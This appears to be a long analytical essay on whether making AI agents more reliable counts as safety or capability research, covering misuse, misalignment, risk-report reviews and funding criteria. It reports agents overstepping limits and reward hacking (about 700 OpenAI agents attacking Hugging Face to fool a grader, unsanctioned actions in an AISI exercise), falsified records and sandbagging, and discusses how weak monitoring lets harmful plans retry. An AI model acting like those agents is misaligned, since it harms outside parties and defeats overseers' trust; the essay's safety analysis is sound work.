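Agents that make fewer errors cause fewer accidents, but they are also better at doing harm deliberately. In Google DeepMind's terms, reliability work reduces mistakes but doesn't by itself make an agent less misaligned or harder for criminals to misuse, and it could make misalignment and misuse more dangerous.

If errors are independent and a single one ruins the plan, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 200-step plan 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The plan might come from a legitimate user who wants to move a company's customer records to a new database, or from a fraudster who wants to run an invoice scam on that company, which involves keeping track of dozens of replies. It might also be the agent's own, such as a plan to get a high score on a test by breaking into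 the computer that grades it.

The chance of success rises from 13% to 82% in all three cases. On this view, reliability makes an agent better at whatever it is doing, so the value of reliability depends on the goal.

### When errors protect people

The extra nine of reliability matters more to the user than to the fraudster, though. The user needs the first attempt to work, because a failure partway through leaves the records half-moved. The fraudster can move on to another company, and at 13% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. For the fraudster, better reliability mostly reduces the effort, cutting the average number of attempts per success from about seven and a half to just over one.

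When an agent has its own harmful plan, how much its errors protect people depends largely on whether anybody is watching. If people notice a failed step and shut the agent down, it gets only one attempt, and its errors are a real safeguard. If nobody notices, it can try again, as the fraudster can.

Reliability can also mean refusing consistently. Against an agent that refuses 99% of harmful requests, a fraudster who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming that each refusal is independent. If the agent refuses 99.9% of them, the chance falls to 10%. So the claim that reliability serves any goal equally well is true of some improvements and false of others:

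| Improvement | Moving the records | Running the scam | Breaking into the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors per step | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Better recovery from failed steps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| More honest reports to the user | Helps | Helps | Hinders |
| More consistent refusal of harmful requests | No effect | Hinders | Little effect, since nobody made a request |
| Asking before irreversible steps | Helps, but takes longer | Little effect, since the fraudster approves | Hinders |

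The last column assumes that an agent pursuing its own plan still reports honestly and asks permission, but an agent with a strong enough reason to cheat might do neither.

### Misalignment and misuse

A fraudster needs an agent that does what the fraudster wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a related dilemma for hypothetical future AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If such a system doesn't pursue the goals its designers intended, it might take power for itself. If it does pursue human goals, whoever controls it could use it to take power over everyone else. Better control over an AI's goals therefore reduces the first risk but can increase the second.

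They think the trade-off is avoidable in principle, because a method could reduce misalignment without making misuse easier. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do make misuse easier. They also suggest that the same trade-off might exist for today's systems, with less at stake.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is ambiguous when the two want different things. If the user is a fraudster, the developer wants the agent to refuse and the user wants a working scam. An agent that refuses is reliable for the developer but useless to the fraudster. Training the agent to carry out long plans helps fraudsters as well as legitimate users. One way to ease this trade-off is to train it to recognize fraud, which helps only the legitimate side.

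### Arguing that a model is safe because it can't do much harm

If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, its developer doesn't need to know whether it would want to. Inability is therefore an attractive basis for a safety argument, especially since motives are hard to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game the benchmarks.

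Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in arguing that the risk from misaligned models is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without people noticing. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring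 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring matters here because an agent's errors protect people best when somebody is watching for them.

Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Limited capability also covers more than a high error rate. A model might fail to hide a plan because it lacks some skill altogether, and making it more reliable at what it can already do wouldn't give it that skill, so reliability research weakens only part of this safeguard.

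Unreliability may not limit harmful plans for long. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. In the simple model, that is equivalent to adding a nine to per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. If harmful plans follow the trend, an agent that completes a 200-step plan 13% of the time will complete it 82% of the time a year later.

A developer could also miss a model crossing a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

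Research that removes errors sooner leaves less time to develop safeguards that would work against a competent agent. This concern is about timing and doesn't justify keeping agents error-prone forever. Errors will become rarer anyway, and any developer who relies on them for safety will eventually need a better argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI carried out something very close to the third plan. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models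 and data.

The agents were looking for a general way to fool the software that scored the exercises, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

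Individual errors did little to stop the group. Some agents crashed or ruined their own runs, sometimes in experiments they had volunteered for to gather information for the others, but the rest carried on. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. The formula for a single agent's chance of finishing a plan doesn't apply to a group like this, because one agent's failure doesn't necessarily end the plan.

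During the period METR studied, the group still never achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the scoring software. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

Errors can stop a harmful plan, but they can also lead to worse harm, as one mistake the agents shared may have done. The agents believed the software would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so answers the agents already had would have passed. Agents that knew this would have cheated sooner and might have left Hugging Face alone.

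The main model involved, which OpenAI had not released, is one the company describes as highly persistent. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Users also want persistence in an agent that has to complete a 200-step database migration.

### Bias and variance

Would steadier agents have done more harm or less? That depends on whether agents go wrong mostly by pursuing the wrong thing or mostly by being erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

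error = bias² + variance

They give a model the same task many times. Bias is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where the model always goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

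Of the two earlier agents that succeed 80% of the time, the one that always fails the same tasks has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. If a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, the one that fails at random has a bias² of 0.2² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about risky AI behavior. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

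Those questions were also harder, which could have explained the result. So for science questions and coding tasks, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves succeeded about equally often, but the errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. This is the most convincing result in the paper, and it fits the earlier evidence that agents become less steady as a run goes on.

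The results on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so, and the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned to head for the right point faster than they learned to move there steadily. In a survey, people judged more intelligent humans, animals, AI models and organizations to be less coherent, but that is evidence more about people's impressions than about AI.

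Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, reliability research deserves a larger place in safety work, because it is meant to reduce erratic behavior.

Their own remedy shows why the conclusion matters so much. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves bias alone. Suppose bias² and variance start out equal. Averaging 32 answers then cuts the total error by almost half, and incoherence falls from 50% to 3%. That is excellent if the remaining bias is a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry. If the bias is a harmful goal, the averaging has removed the noise that was getting in its way. (Averaging is also often impractical for agents, as Hägele and colleagues point out, because an agent can't usually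 undo an action and try it again.)

### Does incoherence mean there is no goal?

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while erratic behavior becomes rarer. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model's results vary much less.

The measure also tends to classify rare failures as incoherent, whatever causes them. When a result is either good or bad and the chance of a bad one is p, incoherence is 1 − p. If the agent that fails at random improved from 80% to 99% success, its incoherence would rise from 80% to 99%. This effect can't explain why longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent, since they failed about as often as shorter ones. But it makes the measure a poor test of whether an agent has a harmful goal.

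Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Treating all 43 runs as repeats of one task gives an incoherence of 79%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. High incoherence therefore does not necessarily mean that a model's harmful actions are random.

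Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers, and they don't believe training gave the models seriously wrong goals for those tasks. The models they tested were also from 2025 and much weaker than the ones behind the 2026 incidents. The researchers acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to fool a scoring system appear to be an example of reward hacking.

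Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an advanced AI could seek power even if it ran on a jumble of competing habits instead of one consistent goal. Training selects habits because they are useful, and gaining power is useful for many purposes. Such an AI may still be less dangerous than one with a single goal.

The paper is good evidence that ordinary errors become more erratic over long attempts, but weak evidence about agents' goals. Some agents have already steadily pursued a narrow wrong goal, so incoherence alone isn't enough to show that reliability research protects against catastrophe.

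### Agents that do safety research

Reliable agents could also help investigate what other agents are doing. The team investigating the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. The team used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and, in METR's words, had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the analysis. An automated search found 96 transcripts containing records that agents had falsified, but missed several other cases that the investigators came across themselves. More reliable agents would have made the findings more trustworthy.

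The need for reliable agents will grow if agents take over more safety research. A coding agent's mistakes often show up when somebody runs the program, but a wrong conclusion about whether a model is hiding something may not be discovered until it is too late. Safety research therefore needs agents that rarely make such mistakes, or at least flag the doubtful cases.

But reliability isn't enough if the AI doing the research is itself misaligned. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to search for falsified records. Nothing suggests that it shielded the attackers, but if it had, repeating the analysis would expose random errors and not a consistent slant in their favor. Anthropic assesses a version of this danger under the name "diffuse sandbagging", which roughly means deliberately doing slightly worse work across many tasks.

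Reliable agents also speed up capability research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

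Suppose that without agents, dangerous AI would arrive in four years and making it safe would take five years of safety research. If agents double the speed of both capability and safety research, dangerous AI arrives in two years, when safety researchers have done only four of the five years' work. Everyone else also has half as long to prepare. If agents instead triple the speed of safety research and double the speed of capability research, safety researchers finish in 20 months, four months before dangerous AI arrives.

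Developers can influence that balance by assigning more agents to safety research or by slowing capability research while safety research catches up. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported after the incidents of summer 2026 that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety.

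## The argument over safety research that also makes AI more useful

A company that slows its training so that safety can catch up assumes that safety and capability can advance at different speeds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, questioned that assumption in January 2023. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he complained that people treat capabilities and alignment as separate directions, with bad researchers working on one and good researchers on the other. He thought "they're almost the same thing", because progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and vice versa. He also wanted much more safety work.

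Altman's view fairly describes some safety research. About half of the safety benchmarks in the 2024 safetywashing study closely tracked general capability. But faster progress doesn't necessarily make people safer. Weak systems can't cause the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most, so building stronger ones sooner doesn't remove a danger that people already face. The risk of catastrophe depends on how safe an AI is by the time it can do great harm. Altman's view is more convincing for ordinary accidents, because agents already wipe folders by mistake and a smarter agent would do so less often.

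### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that safety researchers should try to improve safety without also improving capability. They regard the effect of intelligence on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. If a researcher raises a model's safety score and also makes the model more capable, they call the extra capability a capabilities externality. The model may then be no safer overall, despite its higher safety score.

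Some of their examples apply directly to agents. An agent that understands the world better can do more and is also less likely to cause unintended side effects. One that plans further ahead can reach harder goals and may also be more careful about steps it can't undo.

They make two recommendations. The milder is to improve the balance between safety and capability, which they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. The stricter is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. In both cases, they want researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, because safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would.

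They illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a researcher could report progress on detection just by training a more accurate classifier. Other methods improve detection without making the classifier more accurate. These methods are also necessary in the long run, because even if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, a classifier would rate an unusual image as more anomalous than an ordinary one only about 88% of the time.

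Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate that some researchers will say they need stronger models to study certain dangers. They reply that researchers can work on many neglected problems now, and that the rest of the field will build stronger models anyway. Some companies might argue that they should win the AI race because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and suggest that more money for safety research might reduce risk better. They largely accept a third objection, that safety research could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier, and they advise the field to guard against this as other industries do.

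### Commercial value and general capability

Agent reliability is an awkward case for the stricter recommendation, because errors are a major reason companies don't use AI more widely. Some safety researchers made this objection soon after Altman's interview, arguing that any robustness research that works on real products makes those products more valuable. Honesty research does too, since a search company will hesitate to release a model that confidently states falsehoods. A researcher who avoided every such side effect could not work on many of AI's current problems.

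Defenders of the recommendation answered that commercial value is different from general capability. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones, but customers may still pay for the resistance. The defenders conceded that companies deploy a system sooner when it seems safe, which could bring dangerous AI slightly closer, but they considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They also argued that anyone unwilling to accept this effect would have to stop talking about AI risk in public, because that attracts investment too.

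This is a good answer for some reliability work, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which makes agents easier to sell without making them more capable. It is a poor answer for research that reduces errors per step, because Hendrycks and Mazeika count decision-making over a sequence of steps as a general capability, and an agent that makes fewer errors per step is better at it. By their definition, such research has a capabilities externality even before anyone sells a product that uses it.

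The defenders also expected the boundary between safety and capability research to change with the evidence. They said that if making models resist misleading pictures ever became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, capability researchers would rush into the subject and safety researchers should leave it. Research on long agent tasks may already be in that position.

### Ten units of safety for one of capability

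The critics also thought it was a mistake to reject a project for any gain in capability, however small. They proposed weighing the two effects:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration, where a unit of either takes about the same research effort to produce. Suppose one project yields ten units of safety and one of acceleration, and another yields one unit of safety and no acceleration. The first is better if X is below 9, because its net benefit is 10 − X units of safety and the second's is 1.

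| X | Value of ten units of safety with one of acceleration | Value of one unit of safety with no acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | −2 | 1 |

The stricter recommendation favors the second project whatever X is, but the milder one may not. If the world started with 100 units each of safety and capability, the larger project would raise the ratio of safety to capability from 1 to about 1.09, and the smaller one would raise it only to 1.01. So someone could accept Hendrycks and Mazeika's milder recommendation and still fund a good deal of reliability research.

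Defenders of the stricter recommendation agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters, but they didn't trust researchers to estimate it. People at AI companies have strong incentives to believe their work is mostly about safety, and competition strengthens those incentives. A simple rule against capabilities externalities leaves less room for wishful thinking.

How much that matters depends on how often researchers misjudge their projects. Suppose X is 3 and a team believes that its project offers ten units of safety and one of acceleration, which gives it a value of 7. If the project really offers four units of safety and two of acceleration, its value is −2. The team could have followed the rule and done the smaller project, worth 1. If p is the chance that the team is wrong in this way, the larger project is worth 7 − 9p on average, so it is the better choice as long as p is below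 two-thirds. With a larger X or worse mistakes, the rule would look better.

People can also disagree about how much safety progress a project makes. Someone who worries only about catastrophe might give half a unit of safety progress to a method that prevents accidental deletions. If the method also causes one unit of acceleration, it does net harm for any X above 0.5. Someone who counts lost databases as a serious harm would give it many more units, and might even welcome the faster arrival of useful agents, which would make X negative. The critics think that people who call a project harmful on balance often just doubt that it makes anyone safer, which would be an objection even if the project caused no acceleration.

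### How much safety research speeds up AI

The critics thought that safety research did little to speed up capabilities anyway. Their estimate assumed that 10% of AI researchers work on safety and that none of them worries about advancing capabilities as a side effect. Adding 10% more researchers to capability research might speed it up by only about 3%, because many would duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities, so the critics put the speedup from their work at less than 1%.

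A more detailed version of the estimate multiplies three numbers. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. For each month of safety progress, they therefore advance capabilities by A × B months. If advancing capabilities by a month does C times as much harm as advancing safety by a month does good, then their work does A × B × C times as much harm as good.

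The critics guessed that A was between 1% and 10%, B was about 10%, and C was about 10. The harm is then between 1% and 10% of the benefit. They thought that people who worried more about externalities mostly disagreed about B:

| Value of B | Harm as a share of benefit, if A is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

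Avoiding safety research that makes AI more capable also slows progress on safety. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the remaining 70% and probably lose more than 30% of their progress for the same effort.

The people who made these estimates acknowledged that they were rough guesses, and they made them when AI agents did very little AI research. Better agents can now speed up the research itself. Suppose ten people in a field of 10,000 find a way to make research agents 1% more productive. If half of the field's progress depends on those agents, overall progress speeds up by about 0.5%, although the team makes up only 0.1% of the field. For that team, B would be at least 5. Agents also speed up safety research, so this doesn't prove that the work is harmful, but the old estimate of 10% is probably too low for research on agent reliability.

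### The case of human feedback

An average can also hide a rare project with a huge effect. People who worry about externalities often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this kind of training among safety goals with predictable capabilities externalities, because people prefer smarter models. They suggest teaching models more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of people's preferences about how to do a task.

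An alignment team at OpenAI used human feedback to build InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions better and so was more reliable in the everyday sense. The work also helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Defenders of the stricter recommendation argue that ChatGPT would otherwise have arrived much later, and that its success pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI.

The critics blamed the excitement on how OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free for anyone to use. Anthropic had already trained a very similar assistant and used it for research with almost no publicity. On this view, people should object to a company's decision to generate hype, not to the safety research that made the product better.

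Altman's account gives this reply some support. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls that OpenAI had offered the underlying model to outside developers for about ten months before it made ChatGPT. He had expected one of them to build a chat product with it, and OpenAI kept encouraging people to try. Evidently the model couldn't start the boom without a popular product. But OpenAI couldn't have released the same product without the model, so the alignment team's work still contributed. How much that work sped up the boom depends on how soon someone else would have done it, which nobody knows.

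The critics also thought that OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3, an earlier model that was much bigger than its predecessors, had caused the larger acceleration. Some of the people behind that decision cared about safety, but they were deliberately pursuing a large advance in capability. The critics had more sympathy for a rule against pursuing such advances in order to study safety sooner, since researchers can often wait until stronger models exist. Such a rule would still allow most reliability research.

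### Whether companies will fix reliability anyway

Even if reliability research does no harm, it may be a poor use of money meant for safety. Companies lose customers when agents make mistakes, so they have good reason to fix the mistakes themselves. A foundation could do more good by funding problems that nobody else will pay to solve. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to consider how important, neglected and solvable a problem is. They expect problems that don't fit companies' short-term incentives to be more neglected, and they call general capabilities "obviously not neglected".

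The file deletions of July 2026 fit this argument well. OpenAI began fixing the problem within days, and the model it released in September did much better in tests. An outside team funded by a grant would have struggled to keep up.

Other reliability problems have lasted longer despite strong demand for a solution. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. Yet consistency and discrimination have improved little in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. They suggest calibration and safety improved more because developers trained for them, though companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

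Slow progress doesn't prove neglect, because companies may be spending heavily on a problem that is hard to solve. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether consistency and discrimination are harder to improve or just not yet a focus of training.

The market may reward some kinds of reliability less than others. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, but they may never find out that it skipped half of a long review. Buyers can compare success rates on public benchmarks, but they rarely see how well each agent's confidence predicts its failures. Companies can also sell unreliable agents when people are there to catch the errors. Rabanser and colleagues think this is how coding assistants became so widely used despite their flaws. The incentive to fix errors should grow as people stop checking, at least when the errors hurt the customer. The car rental firms that lost their bookings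 in the PocketOS accident weren't customers of Cursor, which made the agent, so their losses put less direct pressure on it.

A safety funder could therefore support work on failures that customers can't see or that mostly hurt other people. Funding can also do some good on failures that companies would fix anyway, by producing a solution sooner. Suppose one kind of accident happens 500 times a month, and companies would eliminate it in a year. An outside team that finds the same solution in nine months prevents 1,500 accidents. Whether that is worth the money depends on what else the team could have done.

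The argument from neglect also weakens the claim that reliability research is dangerous because it speeds up AI. If companies would have found a solution three months later, an outside team that finds it first brings its effects on capability forward by at most about three months. Someone can still consistently hold that the work is slightly harmful and a waste of safety money, but it is harder to argue both that companies would have done it anyway and that it brings dangerous AI much closer.

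### Who receives the research

Anthropic's early assistant and ChatGPT were similar technology, but Anthropic and OpenAI did very different things with them. This fits the broader view that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, including advances in safety and alignment. An AI that faithfully obeys its user will help a user who wants to build something dangerous. An AI that always tells the truth can answer that user's technical questions. Tools for understanding what happens inside a model also help developers build the next one faster.

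People who hold this view expect almost any advance in alignment to speed up AI development, because companies immediately use it to improve their products and their developers' tools. But they think an earlier arrival of very powerful AI could sometimes be safer, because AI that arrives late may find an enormous stock of computer chips that it can suddenly exploit. They want researchers to work out who will use a result and how.

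Suppose a team finds a reliable way to detect that a deletion command is aimed at the wrong folder. If cloud providers build the check into their systems, it protects customers from every agent that uses those systems. If an AI company adopts the check but also removes human approval, some of the benefit disappears. If the company trains its next model on the examples the team collected, the model may also get better at handling files in general. The research could have all three effects, and the team can influence them by choosing whom to work with and what to publish.

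This approach is more realistic than a list of approved subjects, but it is harder to follow because researchers have to predict how companies, governments and competitors will behave, often years ahead. Its supporters admit that they have no simple method to offer. It also leaves room for the wishful thinking that the stricter rule was meant to prevent, because a researcher can usually imagine somebody using a result well.

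### Speeding up chosen capabilities on purpose

Some safety researchers now go beyond tolerating capability gains as a side effect, and propose improving certain capabilities because safety depends on them. They want AI to become good at the work that slows down alignment research, especially philosophical and conceptual reasoning, where nobody can check an answer against the facts. The goal is for AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. Handing over the research would also be less risky if the AI doing it were relatively weak.

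A related proposal is to make AI better at strategy. If AI systems understood that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous, they might help people arrange a pause. Even the proposal's supporters warn that a misaligned AI could use the same skill to take power.

The order of events matters as much as their speed in these plans. Suppose that AI will be able to take over safety research in 30 months, but will become dangerous in 24. A project that speeds up the useful skills might bring those dates forward to 20 and 21 months. AI could then take over safety research one month before it became dangerous, instead of six months after. But anyone negotiating a treaty or developing a way to verify how countries use their computer chips would have three fewer months to finish, and better AI may not help them much.

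Opponents doubt that researchers can speed up the useful skills so selectively. AI is unreliable on tasks without checkable answers, and this holds back capability research as well as safety research. Improvements in reasoning also tend to spread beyond their original use. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their mathematics, and telling models to think step by step, which looked like a way to get better answers from existing models, helped inspire today's reasoning models. It is also hard to argue both that a project will produce a large, neglected improvement in AI reasoning and that companies won't benefit much from it.

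The opponents think trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. People can't safely leave alignment research to an AI that flatters them or reports work it didn't do, however good it is at philosophy. They would rather work directly on those faults, although they accept that this can improve products too. That is a reason to prefer research on getting agents to report their work honestly over research on getting them to finish longer tasks, even when both are meant to automate safety research.

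Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter recommendation would rule out the whole plan. The critics' formula could allow it, but only if the gain in safety outweighed the acceleration. Because that acceleration is deliberate, it is probably bigger than the side effects the critics had in mind in 2023.

### A safety-funded route to better models

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team that measures agent reliability, describe reliability evaluation as "a basis for accelerating model development", because developers need to know where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. They wrote this in response to the objection that reliability is redundant once models become capable enough, so they were defending the usefulness of their measurements, not taking a position on how fast AI should advance.

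The paper's acknowledgments list several funders, including Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization and one of the largest funders of AI safety research. OpenAI and Google, which sell agents, provided computing credits. This support doesn't settle whether the project is safety work or capability work, since a funder can have several reasons for a grant and the companies may simply want outsiders to test their models.

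Measuring an agent doesn't change it, so the project has no direct capabilities externality. Its indirect effects depend on who uses the scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to regular use, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. This would delay the release of some agents. The researchers also recommend that developers design and optimize agents for reliability, which may produce more capable agents that are ready for release sooner.

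## Criteria for telling safety work from capability work, tested on cases

Funders and reviewers need a way to classify projects that someone else could apply and get the same answer. People in this debate use at least six criteria, often without stating them exactly. Six kinds of reliability work make a good test, because each could prevent some harm and people could still disagree about most of them:

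- Voting: several calls to a model vote on each step of a task, as in the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.
- Abstention: a developer trains an agent to decline or stop when it is unsure.
- Confirmation: the agent needs a person's approval before doing anything it can't undo.
- Containment: a company keeps snapshots of its data and gives the agent narrow permissions.
- Foresight: a developer trains the agent to predict more accurately what its actions will cause.
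- Benchmark: a research group publishes a test of agent reliability.

### What the work is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer the broadest criterion, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work. They defend it by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, whatever kind of harm it is. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only the methods of safety engineering. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some useful projects before judging their merits. If work on catastrophe prevents more harm than other work, the first community will still fund it.

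That is a good argument for ranking projects by their effects, but the definition depends on aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that a focus on catastrophe can give two papers with similar experiments different labels because only one mentions future systems, but their own wording has the same problem.

If a funder ignored aims and asked only whether the work prevents harm, almost everything would count as safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts both reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions. Its examples of reliability problems include citing court cases that don't exist and failing at mathematical calculations. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A company could probably lower that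 figure just by training a bigger model, and that training would then count as safety work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept this, because they allow a project to belong to more than one field. Training the bigger model would be both safety work and capability work. But then their definition can't separate the two, and all six test cases count as safety work as long as the people doing the work want to prevent accidents.

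Official lists are similarly broad. Casper and Mindermann include controlled environments for agents and better reliability benchmarks among their research priorities. Their companion report on agents lists ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. Confirmation, containment and the benchmark therefore have official support as safety measures.

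Voting is harder to classify, even within the chapter on malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues want agents to fail less often, but they also list the ability to reach goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. In February, they gave agents' failures on long tasks as one reason why current systems couldn't cause it. Voting would reduce the chapter's first malfunction, unreliability, but also remove an obstacle to the second, loss of control.

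### Whether the score follows capability

Ren and colleagues define AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They check for this with the capabilities correlation, which measures how closely a benchmark's scores follow general capability across models.

The best reason to use this criterion is that reasonable-sounding verbal arguments about what counts as safety are easy to make for either side. Ren and colleagues collect examples about resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. One side argues that becoming more resistant to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, so this resistance must be separate from capability. The other side replies that self-driving cars aren't widespread because they aren't robust enough, so robustness must be a capability. When measured, the correlation with capability depended on the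 test. It was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and −28.4% for computer-generated jailbreaks.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a test that rewarded models for avoiding the letter "q" might have no correlation with capability, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The criterion also applies only to scores, not methods, and some safety measures, such as users' backups, don't give models a score.

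### The same model with and without the method

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing a method directly, which researchers can do by running the same model with and without it. The method passes the milder version of the test if it improves safety by more than the gain in capability alone would. The stricter version also requires general capability to stay roughly unchanged.

Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 test tasks and deletes the wrong data in 20 of them. More capable models have tended to make eight fewer wrong deletions for every 100 extra tasks they complete. That trend predicts how many deletions to expect from capability alone:

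expected deletions = 20 − 0.08 × (tasks completed − 800)

The method's own contribution to safety is the expected number minus the actual number. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Change to the agent | Tasks completed | Wrong deletions | Deletions expected from the trend | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Voting | 900 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Abstention | 775 | 8 | 22 | 14 |
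| Confirmation | 800 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Foresight | 850 | 10 | 16 | 6 |

A company could truthfully advertise that voting nearly halves the number of wrong deletions. But a more capable model that completed 900 tasks without voting would have made almost as few, so nearly all of the improvement is what would be expected from the gain in capability. Foresight prevents six more wrong deletions than the trend predicts, so it passes the milder version of the test, but it fails the stricter version because the agent also completes 50 more tasks.

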